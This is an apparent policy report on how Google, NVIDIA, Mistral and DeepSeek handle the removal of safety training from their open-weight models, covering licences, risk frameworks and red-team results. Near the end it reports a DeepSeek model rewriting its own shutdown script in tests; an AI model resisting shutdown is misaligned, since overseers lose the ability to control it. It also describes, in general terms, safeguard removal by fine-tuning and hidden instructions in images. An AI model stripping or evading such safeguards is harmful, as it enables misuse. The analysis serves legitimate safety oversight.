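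Alice had not notified Google before sharing the findings with the newspaper, but the Gemma 4 technical report, which Google published about two months later, didn't mention safeguard removal either. By then, the maker of a removal tool had told the Financial Times that he removed Gemma 4's safeguards within 90 minutes of its release.

### What does "monitoring downstream model usage" amount to?

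Google promises this in the Gemma 4 report but doesn't say what it looks for, how, or what happens when it finds something. Its earlier reports were slightly more specific. For Gemma 2, it said it would work with academics and developers, and do its own monitoring, to flag malicious use through a contact email address. For Gemma 3, it made a similar promise without giving the address. Both times it said it had not yet received any reports of malicious use. The Gemma 4 report omits that statement without explanation.

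In the Gemma 4 model card, Google relies on education and on "reporting mechanisms for users to flag misuse". Malicious users are unlikely to report themselves, so reports will mostly come from researchers, journalists and victims.

Google can monitor Gemma properly when it runs the model itself. In *GEMMA API. Important question*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a hobbyist, Dawid_M, asked about the rules and was told that people who use Gemma through Google's API must follow its API terms and Prohibited Use Policy. The reply contrasted this with downloading the weights.

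Google can see the Gemma variants that people publish, though not how they use downloaded copies in private. It had counted more than 100,000 variants by April 2026, and *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) announced in August that Gemma had passed one billion downloads. Since Google can count the variants, it can presumably search them for versions that advertise the removal of safeguards, report the worst to hosting sites, and publish what it finds. It doesn't say in the Gemma 4 launch post, technical report or model card that it does any of this.

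Riviere and colleagues wrote that, because the Gemma models are open, responsibility for safety "also relies on downstream developers". Google gives these developers a toolkit for building safer products and ShieldGemma 2, a Gemma 3-based filter for harmful images. These tools help developers who want a safe product but don't stop anyone from building an unsafe one.

### What Google gave up with the new licence

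Google released the first three generations of Gemma under its own terms. The *Gemma Terms of Use* banned the uses listed in a separate policy, the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which applied the bans to "Gemma or Model Derivatives". Someone who fine-tuned Gemma was therefore still bound by them. The bans covered dangerous, illegal and malicious activities, including generating child sexual abuse content.

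Google also reserved the right to restrict "remotely or otherwise" any use it reasonably believed broke the agreement, according to the terms reproduced on NVIDIA's *gemma 7b base* catalogue page. Another clause required users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version, as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) noticed on launch day.

Gemma 4 was the first Gemma generation released under Apache 2.0, The Decoder reported in *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing* (2026). This standard open-source licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, provided they keep certain notices. It doesn't list forbidden uses, let Google restrict uses it disapproves of, or require users to update the model. Ordinary law still applies to how people use it.

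The old controls were weaker than they looked because Google had no evident way to enforce them on other people's machines. The update clause might have helped Google replace a faulty model, but only among people who followed it.

The most useful thing Google lost with Gemma 4 was probably its ability to complain about a breach of contract. If someone publishes a Gemma 3 variant and uses it for fraud, Google can tell the hosting site that this person is violating Google's terms. For a Gemma 4 variant, Google would have to rely on the law or the site's own rules. This matters most when a variant is clearly meant for harm but may not be illegal to publish.

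The change did benefit businesses. Willison disliked the update clause because a new version can break carefully tested prompts, and a company may not want to build a product on a model whose use Google can restrict. Google said it made the change in response to feedback, so that developers could build "without restrictive barriers" and have complete control over their models.

In 2024, Google said it did not simply use an open-source licence because existing open-source concepts did not always fit AI, and because a lack of restrictions could raise risks "in the hands of a malicious actor". Its Gemma 4 launch post doesn't discuss misuse or explain why this worry no longer justifies Google's own terms. Under trust and safety, Google says that Gemma 4 goes through the same infrastructure security protocols as its closed models.

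Google still has some say over the use of the Gemma name. In its *External Gemma Model Variant Guidelines*, Google tells people who publish variants not to make "gemma" part of the model's own name or imply that Google endorses their work. Someone could remove the safeguards from Gemma 4 and still follow both rules.

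## What does NVIDIA's risk framework say about changes to its open models?

NVIDIA admits in its framework that it has fewer ways to reduce risk once people can download a model. It promises to limit some fine-tuning in one of its own tools, but it doesn't commit to testing what a model can do after someone has retrained it. For a while, NVIDIA's main licence for open models ended the rights of anyone who removed a model's guardrails. The replacement licence, introduced in April 2026, doesn't include that term.

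NVIDIA sells the chips that most AI companies use, so it gains when people run and adapt models on their own hardware. It advertises Nemotron partly as a model they can use this way. *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026), which announces Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, two of the newest releases, describes the company's open models as a foundation that organisations can customise with their own data.

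NVIDIA's risk framework, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), explains how the company rates its models and what it does about the dangerous ones. It took effect in August 2025 and seems to be the latest version. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes it as one of 12 such policies in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

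### How NVIDIA decides which models need scrutiny

NVIDIA starts with a preliminary assessment while designing the model. Staff rate the model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and how independently it acts. The highest rating becomes the model risk (MR) score. For example, a model that only recognises objects gets a 1 for capabilities, but its score rises to MR3 if it is intended for hospitals.

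| Score | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy | What NVIDIA requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR1 | Retail, entertainment, no intended industry | Object detection, machine translation | Answers requests through an API | Engineers document test results |
| MR2 | Finance, education, farming | Text generation, image synthesis | Deterministic agent | Engineers document test results |
| MR3 | Healthcare, transport, politics | Molecule discovery | Non-deterministic agent | Engineers also document mitigations, with periodic reviews |
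| MR4 | Defence and security | Many "distinct" capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Detailed risk assessment and approval from the business unit's leader |
| MR5 | None listed | Many "undefined" capabilities | Autonomous agent that needs no user approval | Detailed risk assessment and approval from an independent committee |

Nemotron models write text and code, interpret images and run agents, so they could reasonably score a 4 or a 5 for capabilities, depending on whether staff consider those capabilities distinct or undefined. The choice matters a lot because at MR4 the head of the business unit that wants to release the model approves it, while at MR5 a body such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee decides.

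Intended use is a poor guide to the risk of an open-weight model, because NVIDIA can't enforce it. The framework gives the lowest rating to a model with "no intended industry", although such a model could be used in any industry. NVIDIA also promises to reassess a product when its use changes. If the company moved a product from transport to defence, the score would rise from MR3 to MR4 and a business leader would have to approve the new version. But NVIDIA might never find out that a customer had made the same change with downloaded weights.

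NVIDIA staff can lower a model's risk score by restricting the model. Simkin and colleagues say an MR5 model could become MR4 if NVIDIA tested it under well-defined conditions and then used technical means to confine it to those conditions. This could work for a hosted model or one inside a locked-down product, but anyone with the weights can remove the restriction.

### How NVIDIA scores a hazard

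The detailed assessment looks at particular hazards. Simkin and colleagues name four that frontier models may present: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion and manipulation, and discrimination on a large scale. Staff give each hazard a score from 1 to 64 using this formula:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency is scored from 1 for a very low probability to 4 for a high one. Each of the other factors is scored 0.5, 1 or 2, with 2 the worst. For example, a permanent hazard gets a 2 for duration, and one that is easy to detect gets a 0.5 for detectability.

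NVIDIA gives the example of a model that produces disinformation in response to adversarial prompts, a hazard it initially scores at 49. The score falls to 5 after NVIDIA adds a filter that blocks toxic prompts, a limit on how fast people can send requests, and an invisible watermark that makes the output easier to detect.

NVIDIA doesn't show the factors behind its example score of 49, and no combination of the values on its scale multiplies to that number. The closest possible score is 48. The example appears in a template, so the number may be only a placeholder.

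Suppose instead that staff follow the scale and rate disinformation as highly probable (4), permanent (2), instantaneous (2), hard to detect (1) and random (2). The score is 4 × (2 + 2) × (1 + 2) = 48. If the three controls work as well as possible on a hosted model, probability falls to 1, and speed of onset and detectability each fall to 0.5. The score is then 1 × (2 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 2) = 6.25, close to NVIDIA's 5.

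If NVIDIA published the same model's weights, a user could run the model on their own computer without the prompt filter or any limit on requests. The score would then be 40 if the watermark survived, and would return to 48 if the user also generated text without it. These controls accounted for nearly all of the improvement in the score, and the user would decide whether to keep them.

Another weakness that matters for open weights is that the formula's severity score reflects how long a hazard lasts and how quickly it begins, but not how many people it harms. An attack with a very low probability can't score above 16, even if it would kill thousands of people, and a highly probable nuisance that gets a 1 on every other factor also scores 16. The main worry about publishing a very capable model is that one of its many users will do something rare and terrible, and the formula understates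 that kind of risk.

Simkin and colleagues say that the exact numbers matter less than comparisons between models and hazards, and that NVIDIA will stress-test frontier models against extreme but plausible scenarios. The stress tests might make up for some of this. But they don't give a score at which NVIDIA would refuse to release a model. The MR score determines who must approve a model, while the hazard score has no fixed consequence.

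### What NVIDIA says about open weights and fine-tuning

In its most direct passage on open weights, NVIDIA says it has "fewer opportunities to mitigate potential risks" once people can download a model. It adds that a downloadable model isn't always riskier than a complete system, and that staff should consider the hazards and possible mitigations in light of how they deploy the model. NVIDIA doesn't set a stricter threshold or a separate test for models it plans to publish.

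A second passage covers frontier models before release. If a model shows frontier capabilities, NVIDIA will "initially restrict access to model weights to essential personnel". The word "initially" would allow NVIDIA to publish the weights later, but it doesn't state the conditions for doing so. Google's framework at least requires a judgment that the benefits outweigh the risks.

In the third passage, NVIDIA promises to restrict "at-will fine tuning of frontier AI models without safeguards in NeMo customizer", its software for adapting models. It wants to make it harder for users to retrain a model on data about dangerous tasks or get the model to refuse less often. These are the two main dangers of malicious fine-tuning, so NVIDIA understands the problem.

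However, the promise applies to one tool, and someone who has downloaded the weights can use another, such as NeMo RL, an open library that NVIDIA itself publishes. The promise is also limited to frontier models, which NVIDIA said it wasn't developing. The framework put no limit on fine-tuning the models NVIDIA was releasing.

Several of the other measures depend on NVIDIA still controlling the model, such as checking the identities of heavy users, blocking people who try to get around safeguards, returning to an earlier version, and withdrawing the model from the market as a last resort. One measure, filtering the training data to remove examples that could make misuse more likely, would still have an effect after the model is downloaded. The only example NVIDIA gives of such data is known images of child sexual abuse.

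### Is NVIDIA still not developing frontier models?

Simkin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that frontier models "are not currently under development at NVIDIA". The company's ambitions have grown since then. In August 2026, people working on Nemotron 4 told The Information that NVIDIA wanted it to challenge the world's top open models, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026). On 1 December, NVIDIA announced that the first model in the family, Nemotron 4 Super, would arrive in early 2027 with "frontier accuracy" in coding and office work.

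NVIDIA is developing frontier models in the ordinary sense, or at least marketing them as such. But its framework defines a frontier model as one that "exceeds the capabilities present in the most advanced models currently in existence", so Nemotron 4 could match the best models in the world and still not qualify. The best open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones by some months, so a developer of open models could go years without making a frontier model by this definition.

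Google's definition has a similar gap, but it compares a new model only with Google's other models. NVIDIA's gap is wider because its definition compares a new model with everyone's models. An open-weight NVIDIA model released in 2027 could be more dangerous than any model available when the company wrote its framework and still not be covered by its promises about weights and fine-tuning.

The framework isn't entirely consistent about this. It also uses MR5 as its category for frontier models, and a model can reach MR5 just by having a wide variety of undefined capabilities. By that definition, Nemotron 4 might get the committee review after all. NVIDIA could resolve this by publishing the MR score of each model it releases.

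### What tests of Nemotron show about modification

Before release, NVIDIA tests its models with public benchmarks, human experts who try to provoke harmful answers, and Garak, its own scanner, which tries known ways around a model's safeguards. One benchmark, WMDP, tests for knowledge that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. These methods test the model as NVIDIA built it, and the framework doesn't include a test in which staff first fine-tune the model for harm.

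Published experiments show how easily training changes the current models. In *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, describes four attempts to make Nemotron models safer. In one, its staff gave Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 500 dangerous requests, often disguised as innocent ones, and 500 harmless requests that looked similar. After more safety training, the model's risk score fell from 25.8 to 15.3, which Scale AI says is better than many leading models.

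This raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused from 8 to 12.5 percent, but its score on a difficult science test didn't drop.

Those figures are for the model with its "thinking" mode on, in which it reasons before it answers. With thinking off, the risk score was 56.4 before the extra safety training and 38.1 after it. Anyone who runs the model can turn thinking off without changing the weights. Doing so more than doubled the original model's risk score, and this increase was larger than the reduction from the extra safety training.

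In another experiment, Scale AI trained Nemotron 3.5 Bolt to refuse requests to profile people, such as guessing which job candidates were born abroad. Its refusal rate rose from 8 to 59 percent, and it still completed almost all of the lawful versions of the same tasks. The training took 27 hours of GPU time and cost about $186, roughly what researchers once spent to undo the safety training of a Meta chat model.

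Scale AI was making the models safer, so its results don't show how dangerous a Nemotron model would be with its safeguards removed. But they make it seem unlikely that training in the opposite direction would be difficult or expensive. They also measure what a model agrees to do, not how much it could help with a weapon.

### The guidance NVIDIA wrote with Microsoft

NVIDIA was more explicit about modification in October 2026, when it published guidance with Microsoft for companies that use open-weight models. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026), Microsoft's introduction to the guidance, describes it as a shared list of risks with matching tests and controls. The guidance covers 30 types of risk.

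Markovic (2026), in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, reports that the two companies accept that whoever holds the weights can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour, and that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable". Fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without hurting its performance, so a business team that checks only whether its adapted model still does the job won't notice the loss.

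The guidance advises companies to establish where a model came from before they test how it behaves. A developer can sign a file cryptographically, which lets the recipient confirm that nobody has changed it since. If a model has no signature, the company should record that as an open risk. Testing can't replace checking a model's origin, because a tampered model may behave normally until a particular trigger appears.

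This is good advice for a company that wants a safe model, but it does little to stop someone who removes a model's safeguards on purpose, because that person already knows the model has changed.

### The guardrail clause in NVIDIA's licence

A licence can forbid users from weakening a model's safety guardrails, an approach NVIDIA tried and later abandoned. The conditions for use in the June 2024 version of its Open Model License had no such term and ended rights only for people who filed certain lawsuits (NVIDIA, 2024). By April 2025, NVIDIA had added a term that automatically ended the rights of anyone who bypassed, disabled or weakened a safety guardrail in the model.

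Under the earlier wording, a law firm that fine-tuned the model on its own contracts might have lost its licence without knowing it, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. The licence version of 24 October 2025 ends a user's rights only if they weaken a guardrail without "a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". The firm could now remove a refusal that got in its way, as long as it put a comparable guardrail in place.

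On 2 April 2026, NVIDIA (2026) released a successor, the Open Model Agreement, which has no guardrail term and omits the old requirement to follow NVIDIA's "Trustworthy AI" terms. The new licence is irrevocable unless the user sues someone for patent or copyright infringement over the model or its output, so a company can remove the model's refusals and sell the result without losing its rights. Google dropped its own restrictions on Gemma the same month.

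NVIDIA doesn't use its own agreement for every new model. It lists Nemotron 3.5 Lightning under OpenMDW 1.1, a permissive licence for AI models, so the guardrail clause from NVIDIA's October 2025 licence doesn't apply to that model either. The clause presumably still binds users of older models that NVIDIA released under the October 2025 licence and hasn't relicensed. The separate NVIDIA Community Model License also still prohibits bypassing guardrails.

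The newer agreement also covers some models from other developers. According to NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash* catalogue page, downloads of that Zhipu model from NVIDIA fall under the Open Model Agreement. Zhipu's MIT licence is similarly permissive, so a guardrail clause from NVIDIA would have achieved little, because people could get the same model elsewhere without one.

### Could NVIDIA have enforced the clause?

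Anyone who removed the refusals from a model under the October 2025 licence and posted the result online would have lost their rights automatically, without warning from NVIDIA. The company could then have asked the hosting site to remove the files. It could also have sued in the courts of Santa Clara County, California, or sought an urgent injunction anywhere in the world.

But NVIDIA would first have had to identify the uploader, and it would never have known about people who removed a model's safeguards and kept it to themselves. It would also have had to show that the uploader hadn't added a suitable substitute, which could be difficult if, say, a security company argued that a model for attacking its own test network needed no refusals about hacking. It is unclear how far copyright protects model weights, which would matter in a case against someone who never agreed to the licence.

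The clause was still useful against public copies, as Google's old terms were for Gemma. NVIDIA is now better placed than any other developer to act on such a breach because it has bought Hugging Face. But it dropped the clause before the purchase, so it would have to rely on the site's own rules to remove stripped copies of Nemotron.

NVIDIA's October 2025 licence and the April 2026 agreement that replaced it both require users to indemnify the company against third-party claims arising from their use of the model. If someone removes the safeguards from a Nemotron model and a victim sues NVIDIA, that person must cover the cost under these terms, though a criminal would probably be hard to find and unable to pay.

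### Guardrails that users can leave out

NVIDIA offers a large set of safety tools to go with its models. The main one is NeMo Guardrails, an open-source program that sits between the user and the model and can check several stages of an exchange:

- **Input:** it can reject or rewrite a user's request before the model receives it.
- **Dialogue:** it can decide whether the model should answer at all or whether to send a prepared reply.
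- **Retrieval:** it can remove passages from documents that the system looks up to help the model answer.
- **Execution:** it can check what goes into and comes out of any tools the model uses.
- **Output:** it can block or edit the answer before the user gets it.

A developer can connect this program to separate filter models that judge whether text is harmful. NVIDIA publishes one called Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard, which works in several languages. Because the filters are separate, fine-tuning the main model doesn't damage them. They are probably the most useful thing NVIDIA provides to a company that adapts Nemotron in good faith, since they can catch some of the harmful requests that the weakened model no longer refuses. The company can also rerun Garak after fine-tuning to see what the changes broke.

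NVIDIA also signs the models it distributes in its NIM containers, which package a model with the software needed to run it. Customers can use the signature to detect changes made before the model reached them.

The newest addition is Model Risk Bench, which NVIDIA announced on 1 December 2026. It combines the risk definitions from the work with Microsoft, tests, and training methods for reducing the risks, according to 凤凰网's *助力AI管控* (2026), a Chinese news report. Companies can test a model, give it more safety training and then test it again. Cisco contributed tools, including one for tracing where a model came from. The AI research company Goodfire is working with NVIDIA on monitors that look for signs of harmful intent in the model's internal activity, so they don't depend on the model refusing.

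Such a monitor might still work on a model that had lost its refusals, so it could protect against accidental damage better than most safeguards. But it would have to run alongside the model, and someone who had removed the refusals deliberately would have no reason to turn it on.

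## Who does Mistral hold responsible when its models are modified?

Mistral holds the businesses that deploy its models responsible for making them safe. It said this most clearly in a July 2026 statement for Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*: because its models are open weight, enterprises "decide how they're fine-tuned and deployed" and can build in the controls they need. This approach suits a bank that adapts a model for its own staff, but it doesn't address people who deliberately remove a model's safeguards. Mistral's usage policy also doesn't apply to downloaded models.

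### Why Mistral wants customers to set the controls

Mistral was responding to a failing grade from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Mistral hadn't answered the institute's survey. It also warned of "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". It sees open models that outsiders can examine as the check on that power.

Mistral has held this view for years. When Mistral (2024) introduced a restricted licence for some of its models, it still called openness a safeguard for transparency and accountability. In its *Usage Policy* (2025), the company says technology should be "as neutral as possible" and that it trusts customers to choose suitable controls.

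Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, made a more commercial case for open weights when the company published those of Mistral Large 4, its newest flagship, on 29 October 2026. In *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, Nolan (2026) reports Stock's view that customers in regulated industries worry most about losing access to closed models. In June, a US export-control directive had forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks. Stock said this can't happen to a model whose weights are public. But public weights also mean that Mistral couldn't withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous.

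Stock also questioned whether businesses can trust Chinese open models, partly because someone could modify a model to leak a company's secrets. Outsiders could do the same to a copy of Large 4 and upload it, so his warning applies to Mistral's models too.

### Models "not tuned for safety"

Mistral says on its *Model weights* documentation page, which lists releases up to July 2025, that its open models are "not tuned for safety" because it wants users to test and refine their own moderation. It refers anyone who wants a safer model to a tutorial on adding guardrails.

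Releasing a model with little safety training is riskier, although it leaves outsiders less to remove, and Mistral is at least candid about it. A company that reads the page knows it must supply its own filters, while one that relies on another developer's refusal training may not realise how easily fine-tuning can damage it.

Outside tests fit that description. Two Mistral models ranked at the bottom of Tech Against Terrorism's test, alongside the two stripped models. A study of two Pixtral models, which accept images as well as text, found that Pixtral Large was 60 times more prone to producing child sexual exploitation material than leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Euronews, 2025). The two Pixtral models were also 18 to 40 times more likely to give dangerous CBRN information.

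Those multiples are so large partly because the comparison models rarely failed. The testers also hid instructions inside image files. But they accessed both models through hosted services, so the results don't depend on anyone having modified the weights.

Mistral's long, undated model card for Mistral Medium 3.5, a later model with 128 billion weights, has benchmarks, recommended settings, sample code and a heading for fine-tuning, but no safety section. In the card, Mistral gives no results on dangerous abilities, doesn't mention safeguard removal and reports no test of a modified version. Hugging Face listed 13 fine-tuned versions of the model and about 91,000 downloads in a month.

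### What Mistral did before publishing Large 4

Mistral was more careful with Large 4, which has about a trillion weights and is strong at hacking tasks. On 6 October, it initially offered the model only through its API. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the company planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before publishing the weights.

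During that period, Mistral said, security leaders, vetted partners and state authorities would red-team the model (attack it to find weaknesses) with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". This is the closest Mistral came in its announcement to promising a test of a modified model, but "reduced moderation" could mean only switching off the filters around the model or also training away some of its refusals.

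Mistral also kept training the model while people tested it. Three more weeks of training raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28 to 41 percent, so anyone who examined it on the first day saw a weaker model than the one Mistral published.

Mistral publishes results on potentially dangerous abilities, but it presents them as reasons to buy. The preview solved 93 percent of Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions. It also scored 82 percent, the highest of any model, on a test that requires reproducing a real software vulnerability and then patching it. Mistral says some leading closed models score near zero on that test because they refuse the task. A developer with a frontier safety framework would compare scores like these with a danger threshold. Mistral uses the scores, which attackers can also read, to show defenders how the model can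 help them.

The main safety figure Mistral reports for the released Large 4 model is a 96.6 percent refusal rate on malicious cyber requests from three public benchmarks, the highest it measured among open models. It measured 84 percent for Google's largest Gemma 4 model, 87 percent for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and 51 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Large 4 therefore seems to have had much more safety training than the older models that Mistral called "not tuned for safety".

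But Maier (2026) points out in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that anyone can fine-tune this training away, and that the refusal figures don't measure this. The figure for GLM-5.3 is a reason not to rely on them even for unmodified models, because Anthropic's researchers judged that the model had no meaningful safeguards against misuse.

Maier also notes that Mistral saw some cyber misuse in live traffic and is adjusting its guardrails. It can do this on its own platform but not for downloaded copies. According to terms quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, Mistral runs automated moderation on its platform and may use flagged data to improve its products.

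According to Maier, Mistral gives the version of Large 4 with reduced moderation only to vetted partners. Mistral apparently thinks it should know who has a less restricted model. But a skilled team could make one from the published weights without asking Mistral. The partners' version may still have extra abilities that outsiders would struggle to reproduce.

### Does the ban on circumventing safety filters reach downloaded weights?

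Mistral's usage policy, in the version that took effect on 28 November 2025, bans many uses, including weapons development, fraud and child sexual abuse material. But the policy covers products on Mistral's own platform and excludes its "open-source AI models and products", as well as products that run on the infrastructure of customers or partners.

That version doesn't mention circumventing filters, but a later one, which ConductAtlas' *Provision record* captured in May 2026, tells users not to "try to circumvent security protections and AI safety filters". This rule directly follows a ban on using "Mistral AI Products" to attack anyone's security. Unless Mistral also removed the exclusion for open models, someone who strips the refusals from a downloaded copy hasn't broken the rule. Even if it applied, the usual penalties are losing a Mistral account, which that person doesn't need, or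 being reported to the authorities.

Under its terms for customers who run its products on their own infrastructure, Mistral requires them to follow its usage policy only when they use its audio models, some of which can clone voices. It could require the same of paying customers for its other models. People who simply download the weights sign no such contract, so any rule for them would have to be in the licence.

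### What the licences restrict

Mistral has used several licences for its open-weight models, and the main restrictions in them protect its business.

| Models | Licence | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, both Mixtral models, Mistral Small, Large 3 | Apache 2.0 | None on how people use the model |
| Codestral | Mistral AI Non-Production License | No production use without another licence |
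| Pixtral Large, earlier Mistral Large models | Mistral Research License | Other purposes need Mistral's permission |
| Medium 3.5 | Modified MIT | Exceptions for companies with large revenue |
| Large 4 | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License | Companies that offer the model as a service need a commercial licence |

Mistral describes Apache 2.0 as allowing use "without any constraints". That is nearly true, and the licence, which Google also chose for Gemma 4, does not prohibit removing a model's refusals. The Medium 3.5 model card does prohibit infringing other people's rights, including intellectual property rights.

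Mistral's research licence covers any use, modification or distribution of a model, "regardless of the source" of the copy. Mistral could write a similar term to prohibit removing safeguards, as NVIDIA once did, though it would be just as hard to enforce.

Mistral has a more practical option under the Large 4 licence, which requires companies to negotiate with it before selling access to the model. Mistral could insist that they keep filters in place and refuse to host versions stripped of safeguards. The contracts are private, and some may already include such terms. These terms would help against a careless business, but not against someone who runs the model on their own.

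### The child-safety pledge

Mistral accepts a duty before release in at least one area, child safety. In an undated pledge, *Child abuse prevention*, it joins other companies and Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, in committing to shared principles. One is to release and distribute models only "after they have been trained and evaluated for child safety".

The pledge doesn't mention open weights, but publishing them is surely a way of releasing and distributing a model. Mistral also promises to stress-test its models during development, as far as the law allows, for their ability to produce abusive material, including text that sexualises children, because "bad actors will do so regardless". Although Mistral tells Axios that enterprises decide which controls a model needs, in the pledge it accepts that some users are malicious and that the developer should find out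 what they could do.

Mistral's detailed commitments are narrower. It says it will assess models and fix any problems "before hosting on our platforms", which doesn't obviously cover models people download and run elsewhere. It doesn't promise to fine-tune a model for abuse and then test the result. It also introduces the list by saying it "will work towards" these principles.

Mistral also promises a child-safety section in its model cards describing the steps it took to prevent downstream misuse, but the Medium 3.5 card has none. The statement that older open models were "not tuned for safety" also seems inconsistent with the pledge, unless Mistral counts removing abusive material from the training data as training for child safety. Removing that material would be worthwhile, but it does not evaluate the model.

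### Has Mistral published a safety framework?

The Future of Life Institute found no safety and security framework from Mistral as of June 2026. The 2025 usage policy, the child-safety pledge and the Medium 3.5 card set no thresholds for severe risk.

Mistral may have a framework that it hasn't published. It signed the EU's code of practice for advanced AI models, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and the code's safety chapter covers such frameworks for models that pose systemic risk. But if the framework is unpublished, outsiders can't use it to learn how Mistral decided that Large 4 was safe enough to release, or whether Mistral considered what someone could do by retraining the model.

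### What if the user doesn't want any controls?

Mistral's argument depends on deployers wanting their models to be safe. Someone who wants to write malware or produce abusive stories won't build in controls, and will probably remove any that Mistral added. Making the deployer responsible lets the police hold that person accountable afterward, but only if they can find them.

The best reply is that provider controls can hinder defenders more than attackers. In July 2026, OpenAI models breached Hugging Face's servers during testing. Nolan reports that Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with two of Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work, so they switched to an open model from Zhipu. Mistral adds that attackers increasingly jailbreak closed models. If Mistral withheld Large 4, attackers could also use other open models. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 57 percent on an independent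 index of cyber skills, compared with 51 percent for Large 4.

This is a strong reply for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need the same skills and a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it quickly. Mistral could have helped defenders without releasing the weights by giving vetted partners the version with reduced moderation. But Mistral would then decide privately who gets access, and a government could order it to cut those partners off.

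The reply is much weaker for other kinds of harm. Almost no legitimate user needs a model that writes sexual material about children. A biologist might need a model that discusses dangerous viruses. But a new vaccine takes far longer to produce than a software patch, so giving attackers and defenders the same help could leave everyone worse off.

Mistral could hold deployers responsible and still test what each model can do with its safeguards removed, then publish the results before releasing the weights. A hospital or bank would want those results when choosing its own controls.

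## Do DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu address modification at all?

DeepSeek has addressed modification to some extent, but only since 3 December 2026, when it published a policy that requires separate approval before it releases a model's weights. Zhipu's staff have co-written detailed advice on the risks of open weights, but the company said in 2026 that it hadn't published a safety framework of its own. Alibaba keeps its strongest Qwen models closed and offers free filters that people can run alongside its open ones.

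The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most useful outside record of what the three have published. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, including model cards and research papers, and sent the companies a survey, which Zhipu answered but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. It found no published safety framework from any of the three. It also found nothing in the documents for DeepSeek's V4, Zhipu's GLM-5 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max about how the developers had tried to draw out these flagship models' full abilities. A developer would describe a test on a deliberately retrained version in that part of the documentation.

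### DeepSeek's separate approval for weights

DeepSeek offers its models through its website and API and as downloadable weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek approves each form of release separately under its new policy, so a model cleared for its own service won't automatically qualify for download. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also reports that the policy restricts the release of weights.

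The distinction makes sense because the hosted service has protections that a download lacks. Suppose staff find that a model sometimes helps with cyberattacks, but that DeepSeek's filters catch nearly all of these requests. They could reasonably approve the model for the website but refuse to publish the weights. If a single approval covered both, the filters might make the download look safer than it is. Google's framework treats releasing weights as another external deployment, with an exception in its security rules, so DeepSeek's procedure is clearer on paper.

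DeepSeek says in the policy that it will keep releasing open-weight models because this speeds up academic research, encourages innovation and lets outsiders inspect how models behave. It sees the main decision as which channel and conditions suit each model.

DeepSeek will decide whether it can publish a model's weights by comparing the model with the strongest open model available at the time and with leading closed models offered through an API. This is a marginal risk test, and the two comparisons could have quite different results.

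DeepSeek's models usually do worse than the best closed ones. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its report on the V4 models, DeepSeek estimates that it trails the most advanced models by about three to six months. But a future DeepSeek model could be weaker than every leading closed model and still be the most capable model that anyone can run without filters. It would greatly help someone whom a closed model had refused, so this lag isn't much reassurance.

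The comparison with open models is fairer, but DeepSeek may have made the strongest open model itself. It said that V4, in its highest-effort mode, set a new standard for open models. If DeepSeek compares each new model with its own last one, the small increases that Bengio and colleagues warn about could add up across its releases. DeepSeek could avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before it published V4.

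The value of the approval also depends on whether DeepSeek's staff test a version retrained for harm or only the version they plan to release.

DeepSeek's policy refers to red lines from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab. Tse and colleagues found that a framework from the same two organisations relied partly on controls that don't work once a model is downloaded. DeepSeek's separate approval for weights is a natural place to address that problem.

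### What DeepSeek had published about safety before

The V4 report has no section on safety. Its table of contents covers the model's design, training, computing infrastructure, and results on benchmarks and practical tasks such as Chinese writing, search and coding. In V4's documentation, the Future of Life Institute found no mention of tests for biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks, automated AI research, misalignment or manipulation.

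DeepSeek gave more attention to safety when it published its paper on an earlier model, R1, in Nature in September 2025. It rated R1's own safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said the model was much safer when used with DeepSeek's "risk control system". People who download R1 get the model without that system.

A more recent test gives an idea of how much the surrounding protections matter. According to ChinaTechNews, a DeepSeek model evaluated by Concordia AI tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12 percent of the time with them. DeepSeek paid for the evaluation, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), dated 26 November, and the two agreed the fee beforehand. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings.

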